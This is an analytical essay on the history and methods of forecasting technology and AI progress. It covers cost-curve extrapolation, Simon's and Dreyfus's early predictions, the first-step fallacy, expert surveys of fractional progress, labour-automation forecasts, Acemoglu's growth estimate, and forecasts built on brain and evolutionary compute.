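Way and colleagues observe that the cost of an improving technology can be predictable even when the inventions behind it are not. Solar power shows how this can happen. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) breaks the cost of a solar system into dozens of variables, such as the amount of silicon in a panel, its efficiency, the size of the factory and the hours needed to install it. Each invention changes one or more of these variables. One invention was a method of growing large crystals by pulling a seed crystal out of molten silicon, and another was a faster way of issuing permits.

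With so many ways to save money, the total savings do not depend much on any one of them. Suppose 20 separate lines of work each cut the cost by half a percent a year. Together they cut it by nearly 10% a year. If five of them fail, the cost still falls by about 7% a year.

Having many people search for improvements at once also helps. Companies and public institutions in many countries improved solar equipment, drawing heavily on work from the semiconductor and electronics industries, so solar manufacturers benefited from research that others had paid for.

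Demand for a technology helps pay for further cost reductions. Satellites were the first practical use for solar cells, at prices few other customers would have paid. As the price fell, more people could afford panels, and their purchases supported larger factories and more research.

*The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves and says that chipmakers used it to plan their research. The forecast may therefore have helped cause the progress it predicted. But the cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years, so the trend lasted only because customers kept spending more.

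### Are these technologies just the survivors?

People tend to keep long records of technologies that succeed. A product that failed after three years is unlikely to appear in a database of 20-year price trends. Because of this survivorship bias, tests on such a database could make extrapolation look better than it is.

This objection has some merit. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, and capturing carbon dioxide has not become any cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster working partway through that period could not have known which ones to drop. Chemicals and metals made up 39 of the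 remaining 53, so the results provide less evidence about electronics than the total suggests.

How much this matters depends on the forecast. It would usually be a mistake to assume that a randomly chosen technology will get cheaper. It is much safer to assume that a cost that has been falling for years will keep falling, which is closer to what the hindcasts tested. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of their data, but this check cannot correct for technologies that never entered the database.

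A fairer test would use a list drawn up in advance. *MIT Technology Review* has published lists of expected breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges its record to be poor. The paper attributes this to the magazine's probable emphasis on new science, and suggests watching for technologies that are already improving rapidly. That supports extrapolating from an established trend, but it also suggests that technologies without one are harder to forecast.

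### What carries over to AI

The cost tests apply most directly to the price of computing power and the cost of getting a fixed result from an AI model. AI progress also shares some features that kept solar costs falling, since many groups work on it at once and sales help pay for further research. But a few companies pay for most of the largest training runs. If they cut their spending, the trend in training compute could shift as suddenly as the trend in solar installations did when China changed its pricing.

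AI forecasters usually want to predict a date, and faster trends make dates easier to predict accurately. Dividing a forecast's error in log cost by the yearly rate of decline gives the error in years. For solar panels five years ahead, the error is 0.36 ÷ 0.10, or 3.6 years. Transistor costs fell five times as fast, with shocks less than twice as large, so the same calculation gives an error of about 1.1 years.

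AI trends are fast, but most have short records. METR's time-horizon data, for example, start in 2019. If Farmer and Lafond's formula applied to a record of seven yearly changes, more than half of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast would come from misestimating the slope. The choice of model also matters for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* found that equally defensible models of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water gave materially different cost forecasts, even with the same assumed learning rate.

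The biggest difference between forecasting costs and forecasting transformative AI is that a falling cost does not show that a new ability will appear. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies whose products kept the same function throughout the record, so their tests cannot show when a product will start doing something new. Solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper, but supplying solar power after dark still takes batteries, which have their own cost trend. Similarly, a forecaster can use the price of computing to estimate how large a model developers will be able to afford in 2030, but needs separate evidence about what that model will be able to do.

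## Early AI successes and the first-step fallacy

In the 1950s, AI researchers had a handful of programs to extrapolate from, most less than five years old, and a strong sense that the work was going well. They had no long records of prices or speeds.

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

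- A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

### What the programs could do

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the main programs of the period. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played a fairly interesting game by 1955, and an improved version later beat a former Connecticut champion. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. Alex Bernstein's program for IBM played two passable amateur games on a full board in 1957. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the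 Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the address. Simon also mentioned computers that could tell an O from an A, design small electric motors and compose music using Palestrina's counterpoint. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but based the predictions on them and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Dreyfus quotes a later paper in which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence".

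Simon and Newell extrapolated from the state of the art, but without numbers. They had no measure of chess skill to plot, so they could not say how fast programs were improving or how far a beginner was from a champion.

### What happened to the predictions

In October 1960 the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. No computer beat a reigning world champion until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½, as Vardi recalls in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon acknowledged that the forecast was off by a factor of four.

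Deep Blue needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1957. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Bernstein's computer ran 42,000 instructions a second, while Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions a second. Evaluating a position takes many instructions, but even if it took only one, Deep Blue would have been nearly 5,000 times as fast.

Deep Blue also had more chess knowledge. *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), which Simon co-wrote, stresses improvements in that knowledge in the year before the match. One of Deep Blue's designers also said in IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* that the new chips recognised more patterns and so evaluated positions more accurately. But Deep Blue still searched through possible moves and scored the results, as programs had done in the 1950s. That approach did lead to the championship,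 though it took 40 years instead of the predicted ten.

Computers had not proved an important theorem by the 1967 deadline either. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, reported that hardly any expert doubted machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. One reviewer credited his program with finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. As of 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that are important by any standard, decades after the deadline. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to score because the first depends on what critics accept and the second on how one classifies a theory.

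*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a much bolder forecast Simon made in 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That comes close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and machines were nowhere near that capable in 1980.

### The first-step fallacy

Machine translation followed the same course. By 1954, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary that could replace words one at a time. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation over the next ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on the problem, explained that people had expected a finished system soon because researchers solved many problems quickly in the first year. But these were the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Early progress can therefore be a poor guide to later progress, even when researchers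 are on the right path.

Bar-Hillel illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who has been looking for a toy box and finds it. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He argued that giving a computer an encyclopaedia would not help, because people know an unlimited number of such facts.

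The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus argued that the first man to climb a tree could, by that definition, claim progress towards flight to the Moon.

He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell says he took from Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been on a single unbroken path towards true AI, so that even a trivial improvement brings the goal closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to landing on the Moon. Climbing brings the monkey measurably closer to the Moon but can never get it there.

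Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle AI researchers kept running into. His 1965 example was betting on horses. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The program would never finish checking every fact that might matter, but if it ignores some in advance, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. People somehow notice what is relevant without going through a list.

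The expert systems that companies built in the 1980s ran into the same obstacle. These programs applied rules that human specialists had written down. Mitchell explains that the programs often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules.

### Aircraft, rockets and the size of the Earth

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replaced the tree with something more useful, the aircraft. He compared early AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to the first powered aircraft. Reaching the Moon stood for human-level AI. Aircraft changed the world and kept improving, but no aircraft engine can reach the Moon. That takes a rocket, which works on different principles.

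He added that nobody knows how strong the equivalent of gravity is for AI. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would ever reach the Moon, because nobody understood how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. On a larger planet, chemical rockets might never have been powerful enough.

The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, shows how much this matters:

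starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(*v*/*u*)

Here *v* is the speed the rocket must reach and *u* is the speed of its exhaust. A low orbit around the Earth takes about 7.9 km/s, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Without air resistance, the rocket would have to start with about 6 times its final mass. For planets as dense as the Earth, orbital speed rises in proportion to diameter, so if the Earth were twice as wide, the ratio of starting mass to final mass would be 36, and if it were four times as wide, about 1,300.

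An engineer can measure an engine's exhaust speed and use this equation to calculate how far it falls short. AI researchers have no equation that relates a test score or a quantity of computing power to human-level intelligence.

Brooks drew a stronger conclusion than his analogy supports. He wrote that a hundred years of improvements to the basic design of current AI would not reach human level, and that human-level AI would stay out of reach for a long time. But if nobody knows what human-level AI requires, we can't know that current methods lack it. He said he held these beliefs before he found the analogy. He also doubted forecasts of human-level AI within 70 years, although astronauts reached the Moon only 66 years after the first powered flight.

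One reader replied to Brooks that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas researchers can build useful parts of a mind along the way. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists learned to make more and more complex ones. The reader also acknowledged the danger that useful intermediate results can encourage people to keep building longer ladders to the Moon.

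### Dreyfus's forecast and what happened

In 1965 Dreyfus made his own forecast. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them well. He thought AI researchers had succeeded with those two and wrongly assumed that the others would follow.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's view of digital computers in 1965 | What they did later |
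|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Looking up words in a dictionary | Suitable | Already successful |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Suitable | Already successful |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Suitable only to a small extent | Beat the best human players |
| Everyday, informal activity | Translation, recognising distorted patterns | Unsuitable | Translated hundreds of languages, recognised images |

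Dreyfus concluded that the slowdown in AI suggested "the boundary may be near". He thought significant progress on the harder activities would require an entirely different kind of computer.

Dreyfus's chess evidence went out of date almost immediately. He had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, describes arranging for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The program beat him soundly. Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

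Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, thought Dreyfus made the error of taking one method's failure to show that no method could succeed, and that he made it throughout his argument. Dreyfus also judged all digital computers by the tiny machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue later showed how much difference that could make. Papert also pointed out that people placing bets overlook facts that turn out to matter too, so a machine need not consider everything to match them.

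Papert's memo is scornful and defends his own field. His claim that AI was not stagnating holds up better for chess than for translation. Mitchell recounts that official reviews in Britain and the United States in 1973 were very pessimistic about AI's near-term prospects, and that funding fell sharply in both countries. For the next ten or fifteen years, Dreyfus's forecast was more accurate than Simon's.

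Stuart Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2*, based on a paper with Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, credits Dreyfus with correctly predicting, although he was an outsider, that the optimism of 1965 would fade, often for the right reasons, such as the difficulty of ambiguous language. But he pushed his predictions too far and did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods to overcome the problems he had identified. By the time of the case study, digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages at least understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

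A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* objected that Dreyfus always answered "never", so he was right in 1965 only as a stopped clock is sometimes right. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus's paper also gave correct explanations. That is a good reason to study the explanations, but it does not justify his claim about a limit.

Dreyfus came close to seeing one way around this obstacle. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and whose parts would not each have a simple function. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run as software on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take too long. Researchers found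 they could train a useful network without knowing those equations. Today's language models routinely interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen correctly.

Simon expected rapid progress to continue, and Dreyfus expected the slowdown to continue. Neither could tell from the programs of the day which methods would come later or how much computing power would be available to run them.

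### Linking the measure to the goal

The first-step fallacy is an error about the link between a measure and a goal. Progress on the measure counts as progress towards the goal only if there is reason to think that improving the first will bring about the second. In chess the link was close, because playing strength was both the measure and the goal. Once chess programs had ratings, a forecaster could have extrapolated them, because the best programs improved smoothly from 1984, according to AI Impacts. For translation, the number of words in a mechanical dictionary was a poor measure, since even a complete dictionary could not be used on its own to determine which of two meanings of "pen" was intended.

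A benchmark's name can make a high score look like stronger evidence of a skill than it is. Mitchell describes benchmarks for "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" on which machines had outscored people by 2021. Some of these machines had learned statistical shortcuts that gave the right answers without the skill the benchmark was named for.

Recognizing the first-step fallacy removes a reason to expect AI soon, but it does not show that AI is far away. A monkey's progress up a tree gives no information about how soon someone else will build a rocket. Within a few years of Mitchell's paper, language models could read and discuss unfamiliar texts far better than the systems she described.

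*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a current version of the problem, the "narrow and general dilemma", in which many AI systems do very well on specific tasks but cannot match the breadth of problems that people can solve. This applies less to the leading AI models of late 2026 than it did to Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A single model can now translate, write software and prove new theorems, so success at one task is better evidence of wider ability than it used to be. But the paper also notes that AI systems can do better on complex problems than on simple ones, which would be strange in a person. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a model that solves a hard problem can also do easier related work. Some researchers still think language models are the wrong path to human-level AI, and the models' successes and odd failures do not settle the question.

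## Forecasts based on what AI could already do, 2012 to 2024

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, proposed asking researchers to estimate how far AI was from human ability. Simon and Newell had never quantified that distance for the programs of 1957. In his blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked how much of the distance to human-level ability a field had covered in the past twenty years. If the answer is a fraction *f* and the pace stays the same, covering the whole distance takes 20 ÷ *f* years.

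Hanson's own estimate was that the methods he knew best, those based on probability, had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, and he had noticed no acceleration. A few others with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. At that rate, getting all the way would take 200 to 400 years, including the twenty already past. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

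The guess was easy to believe at the time. Hanson's favorite demonstration at that year's conference was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its 2,247 sentences true, and only 7.9% described an important event in the video.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, to avoid choosing areas in hindsight that happened to do well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the group later updated, lists the answers. Claire Cardie said natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human ability in twenty years, which implies 100 years for the whole distance. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, which implies more than 2,000 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability before the twenty years began.

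### Why the surveys disagree

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, about how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converts both sets of answers into the number of years remaining from 2020. For example, Melanie Mitchell told Hanson in 2012 that research on analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way in twenty years. At that rate, the whole way would take 400 years. Subtracting those twenty years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372 years, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample.

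| Researchers | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Experience explains part of the gap, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. But it is unclear whether the veterans or the newcomers judged better. Newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen. Or progress may have sped up, in which case someone who joined in 2011 had seen only the fast years, while a veteran averaged them with the slower years before. The survey can't settle this, because its 142-year figure comes from eight people. Hanson's sample was also small, and Open Philanthropy noted that it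 consisted of people he "happened to ask".

The answers about acceleration favour the newcomers. In the 2016 survey, 67% of researchers said progress in their area was speeding up. Only four of the nine who answered this question for Hanson agreed, but nobody he asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported it for language and Jeff Legault for robotics, and both dated it to the previous five years. Dividing twenty years by the fraction of progress made does not account for this reported acceleration.

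Taking the median across subfields causes another problem. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI without contributions from all the others. Something like this happened when neural networks improved quickly and took over translation, speech recognition and much else, so the slow pace of older methods in those areas stopped mattering.

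Cardie's answer, one of the most optimistic in the sample, shows how large the error could be. A straight-line extrapolation from it put human-level natural language processing in 2093. In 2026, language models already match or beat most people at much of what that field worked on, including translating, summarising and answering questions about a text. Robotic grasping, which Dollar rated far lower, is still well behind human grasping.

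### What a constant pace assumes

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replied to Hanson's method while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was still at the frontier. The reply starts with the example of one dollar growing at 10% a year, which takes 217 years to become $1 billion and only 24 more to become $10 billion. An investor who treated $1 billion as a tenth of the way to $10 billion would multiply 217 by ten and expect the total to take about 2,170 years instead of about 241.

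The investor's arithmetic would have worked on a logarithmic scale, where $10 is a tenth of the way from $1 to $10 billion. The dollar grows to $10 in 24 years, and ten times that, 240 years, is about how long it takes to reach $10 billion. Hanson's respondents did not say which scale they had in mind, and probably few had thought about it.

Xu and Shulman then asked what had produced the 5–10%. Over those twenty years, the computing power available for AI research had grown by a factor of roughly 1,000. A forecaster who extends the rate of progress for another 372 years is therefore also extending the growth that went with it. They used two long-run trends:

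- World output grows 3.5% a year, so spending on the largest training run would rise by a factor of about 10⁵.
- The cost of a calculation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so each dollar would buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much.

Together these multiply training compute by about 10⁵³. GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train, so the largest model at the end of the forecast period would take about 10⁷⁶. That is about 10³⁵ times a common rough estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since brains evolved. Xu and Shulman acknowledged that the extrapolation exceeds physical limits, which is part of their point. They argued that something must be wrong with the forecast, because evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation.

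Hanson did not respond to a draft, but judging by his other writing, he might accept that AI needs enormous growth in inputs. He has measured the wait for AI in doublings of the world economy. Each doubling now takes about fifteen years, so three centuries is twenty doublings. He expected that if the economy ever doubled every month, the last ten doublings' worth of AI progress would take ten months. He has also suggested that researchers mostly can't develop better algorithms until hardware is fast enough to try them out.

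That position is consistent, but it makes the comparison with evolution harder to dismiss. Anyone who thinks more hardware will lead to the ideas AI lacks has to explain why human engineers would need so much more hardware than natural selection did, whereas someone who thinks no amount of hardware would supply those ideas can dismiss the 10⁵³ as irrelevant.

Xu and Shulman's own explanation is that people perceive most of the progress toward human-level AI as happening near the end. They point to chimpanzees, whose brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans had passed, yet few researchers would say a chimpanzee-level AI was 90% of the way to human level.

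The choice of driver changes the forecast date even for someone who accepts only the 5% estimate from the argument. If a thousandfold rise in computing power produces 5% of the necessary progress, the remaining 95% requires nineteen more such rises, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. That would take 380 years if computing power rose a thousandfold every twenty years, as in Hanson's period. It would take 82 years at fivefold a year, which is about how fast training compute for the leading models has grown since 2010. Nobody could keep up either pace for that long, but the faster one cuts the wait by more than three quarters without any change in the researcher's estimate.

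The shorter survey forecasts have a milder version of the same problem. Xu and Shulman calculated that the 142-year figure implies a training run of about 10⁴³ calculations, which is arguable but still extremely high. The 36-year figure comes from people who had recently seen the compute for the largest models grow tenfold a year, a rate no one could pay to sustain for thirty more years.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought that AI was at least a century away and unlikely to arrive in a jump so large that there would be little warning.

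### Forecasts of which tasks AI would do

Other forecasters of the period asked which kinds of work AI would take on next, usually starting from whatever the newest systems did well.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the best known of these forecasts. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether state-of-the-art equipment with enough data could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments to rate the automation risk of 702 American occupations. The model used nine measures of how much an occupation needs dexterity, creativity or social skill, which Frey and Osborne considered the main obstacles to automation. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

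In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne expected automation to come in two waves. The first would replace workers in transport, logistics, office support and factories. The second would follow a "technological plateau", as machines slowly became creative and socially intelligent enough to threaten the jobs of managers, scientists and artists. They put mathematicians in the low-risk group because the job involves developing new principles. They rated dishwashers as more exposed to automation than public relations specialists.

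Much of that order has turned out wrong. AI systems in 2026 prove new theorems, illustrate articles and draft press releases, while restaurants still employ people to wash dishes. The 47% is harder to score because Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible and did not predict how many jobs would be lost. Their two decades also run until 2033.

Frey and Osborne did better on software. They wrote that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs to a human's specification, and to do so better than human programmers. Computers could barely do this in 2013, and the forecast came from considering what data existed to learn from. They could have applied the same reasoning to writing and pictures, since the internet was full of both, but they thought a programmer would have to state creative values clearly enough to encode them. Later models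 learned a good deal about what people like from examples and people's ratings, without anyone writing it down.

Three years later, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016) gave executives the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Andrew Ng, who then led a team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese company Baidu, explained that almost all recent progress came from systems that take an input, A, and quickly produce a simple response, B. In photo tagging, for example, A is a picture and B is whether there are people in it.

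A table in the article paired inputs with responses. None of its rows covered answering questions, understanding text, generating images, programming or mathematics, the abilities people most associated with AI by 2025.

This was sensible advice for 2016, and Ng did not say that longer tasks were impossible. He allowed for a breakthrough, though he saw "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence. But a reader who took the rule as a limit would have been badly wrong. A language model also maps an input to a quick response, because it takes a text and produces the next fragment of a word. Researchers got models to write essays and proofs by having them do this thousands of times in a row, adding each output to the next input. Ng's description of the mechanism still roughly fits, but it gave little idea of what the mechanism could do.

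In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, meaning the use of available information to fill in what is missing. An extract in Outlook Business uses credit card fraud as an example. The best methods caught about 80% of fraudulent transactions in the late 1990s and between 98% and 99.9% by 2018. Going from 98% to 99.9% cuts the number of missed frauds by a factor of twenty. The economists added that such systems were a long way from the intelligent machines of science fiction.

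In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb says that when writing the book he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book's examples of disruption leaned towards driving and radiology, but self-driving vehicles took much longer than he expected, and hospitals still employ many radiologists.

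He also thinks the authors underplayed their book's idea that cheap prediction would spread in the same way as cheap arithmetic. When arithmetic became cheap, people first used computers for accounts and ballistics tables, and later for music and images, which nobody had thought of as arithmetic. The book's readers and authors, however, spent the next few years looking for obvious prediction problems inside companies.

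*Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) defends the original description of AI as a prediction machine. The description has some merit, since tools that write and draw do work by prediction. But if "prediction" covers both fraud detection and writing a computer program, the description does little to narrow down what AI will be able to do next.

### Acemoglu's estimate of economic growth

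Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this kind of reasoning to estimate AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, relies on Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, if AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, the productivity gain is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks.

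Acemoglu took the inputs mostly from other researchers' studies:

- Language models could help automate about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those cases.
- It would cut labour costs by about 30% where it happened.
- Labour makes up about half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on each is about 15%.

The affected share is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying by the 15% saving gives 0.69%, so Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the corresponding rise in GDP at 1.1% to 1.6%. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, which compounds to 22% over a decade.

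The arithmetic is sound, but every input describes the AI of the early 2020s. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may need to build a special system for each job, whereas a general language model can be cheaper to adapt. If by the end of the decade AI can help with 50% of tasks, is profitable to use in 80% of those cases, and saves 30% of the total cost, the gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%, about seventeen times the original estimate.

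Language models can already do much more than they could when Acemoglu collected his inputs. But his ten-year forecast period is not over, and his figure could still turn out close, because companies may be as slow to reorganise around AI as factories were around electricity. In that case, his figure would be close for a reason that has little to do with his estimate of which tasks AI could perform.

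### Where extrapolation loses its grip

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that these forecasters each in turn made the mistake of looking at the AI of the day and imagining a better version of it. When programmers wrote explicit rules, economists expected AI to do whatever people could write rules for. When AI classified pictures and predicted fraud, they expected more and better prediction. By 2025 they were picturing cheaper chatbots and image generators.

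Erdil is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne. He quotes them on the need for a programmer to specify a task, but they also argued that machine learning already let computers do much more than follow explicit rules. Their mistake was to assume that whatever machine learning still did poorly in 2013 would be the hard part to automate.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do with at least minimal competence. But it fails for tasks that AI cannot do at all or does very badly, because there is no trend yet to extend. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks, so he thinks a forecaster who only extrapolates will greatly underestimate AI's impact.

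Some arithmetic shows why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an AI system must get all ten steps of a job right. The table gives its chance of doing so if the steps are independent.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test scores only finished jobs, the score stays near zero while the system goes from useless to fairly good at each step, then rises sharply. A straight line through the early scores would put success centuries away, but a forecaster who had measured the steps could have predicted the rise. So a system sometimes appears unable to do a task at all only because of how the test is scored. Erdil's distinction is most useful when the system can't do even the parts of a task, or when nobody knows what the parts are.

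Minimal competence isn't enough to make extrapolation reliable either. Computers could translate and answer simple questions in 2013, so by Erdil's standard language should have been a good case for extrapolation, yet Cardie's estimate of 20% progress led to a forecast of 2093. Hanson lacked a quantity measured on a suitable scale. He had only one impression per person of how far a field had come, which he extrapolated in a straight line.

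Erdil also chose only examples of forecasts that were too cautious. Simon, too, reasoned from existing programs, but he was far too optimistic.

### Reasoning from what the brain needs

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. He lists four things that should together be enough to match it: the brain's computing power, as many training calculations as the brain performs in a lifetime, as much data as a person takes in, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He thinks that for most tasks developers already have the first three and lack only the algorithm.

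To estimate when someone will find it, Erdil asks how much computation the search might take. Evolution found the brain's algorithm, and thermodynamics limits the useful computation that evolution could have done to about 10⁴⁵ calculations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. Erdil assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed in each tenfold increase between the developers' total and evolution's limit, and he expects total computation to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

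Fifteen tenfold increases separate 10³⁰ from the ceiling, and a thousandfold rise covers three of them, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this in case the forecasting model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the AI.

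The result changes less than one might expect when the inputs change. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 3/19, or 16%. Lowering the ceiling to 10⁴¹, closer to some other estimates of what evolution used, gives 3/11, or 27%. The most important assumption is that each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, and Erdil's only support for it is that there is no obvious way to narrow down the possibilities. Researchers also search differently from evolution. They can reason about why a method fails, which might make the search much shorter, but they could also spend years improving a method that leads nowhere.

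Like other brain-based forecasts, Erdil's depends on extrapolation, because the thousandfold growth by 2030 is a projection. But it extrapolates computing power instead of test scores, so a forecaster can use this method even when every score is zero.

Progress since Erdil wrote makes his 10% probability for 2030 look too low, though it is hard to check in 2026. His reasoning also led to a prediction that is easier to test, about the order in which abilities would arrive. He expected people to be hardest to beat at seeing and moving, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine those abilities and very little time to refine scientific reasoning. He thought that requiring scientific skill made a task more exposed to AI in general, whereas the study behind Acemoglu's 20% figure had treated that skill as protecting a task from language models.

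He has been right about this so far. By late 2026 AI had produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, while robots were still much worse than people at ordinary housework. He had some evidence when he made the prediction, because reasoning models had already made large gains in mathematics by March 2025. But anyone could have made the argument from evolution in 2013, when Frey and Osborne put mathematicians among the workers least at risk from automation.

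## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

Other forecasters used the brain or evolution as a threshold before Erdil did. Since the 1980s, they have extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when machines would match one or the other.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) describes how Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule, but nobody had built human-level AI by then.

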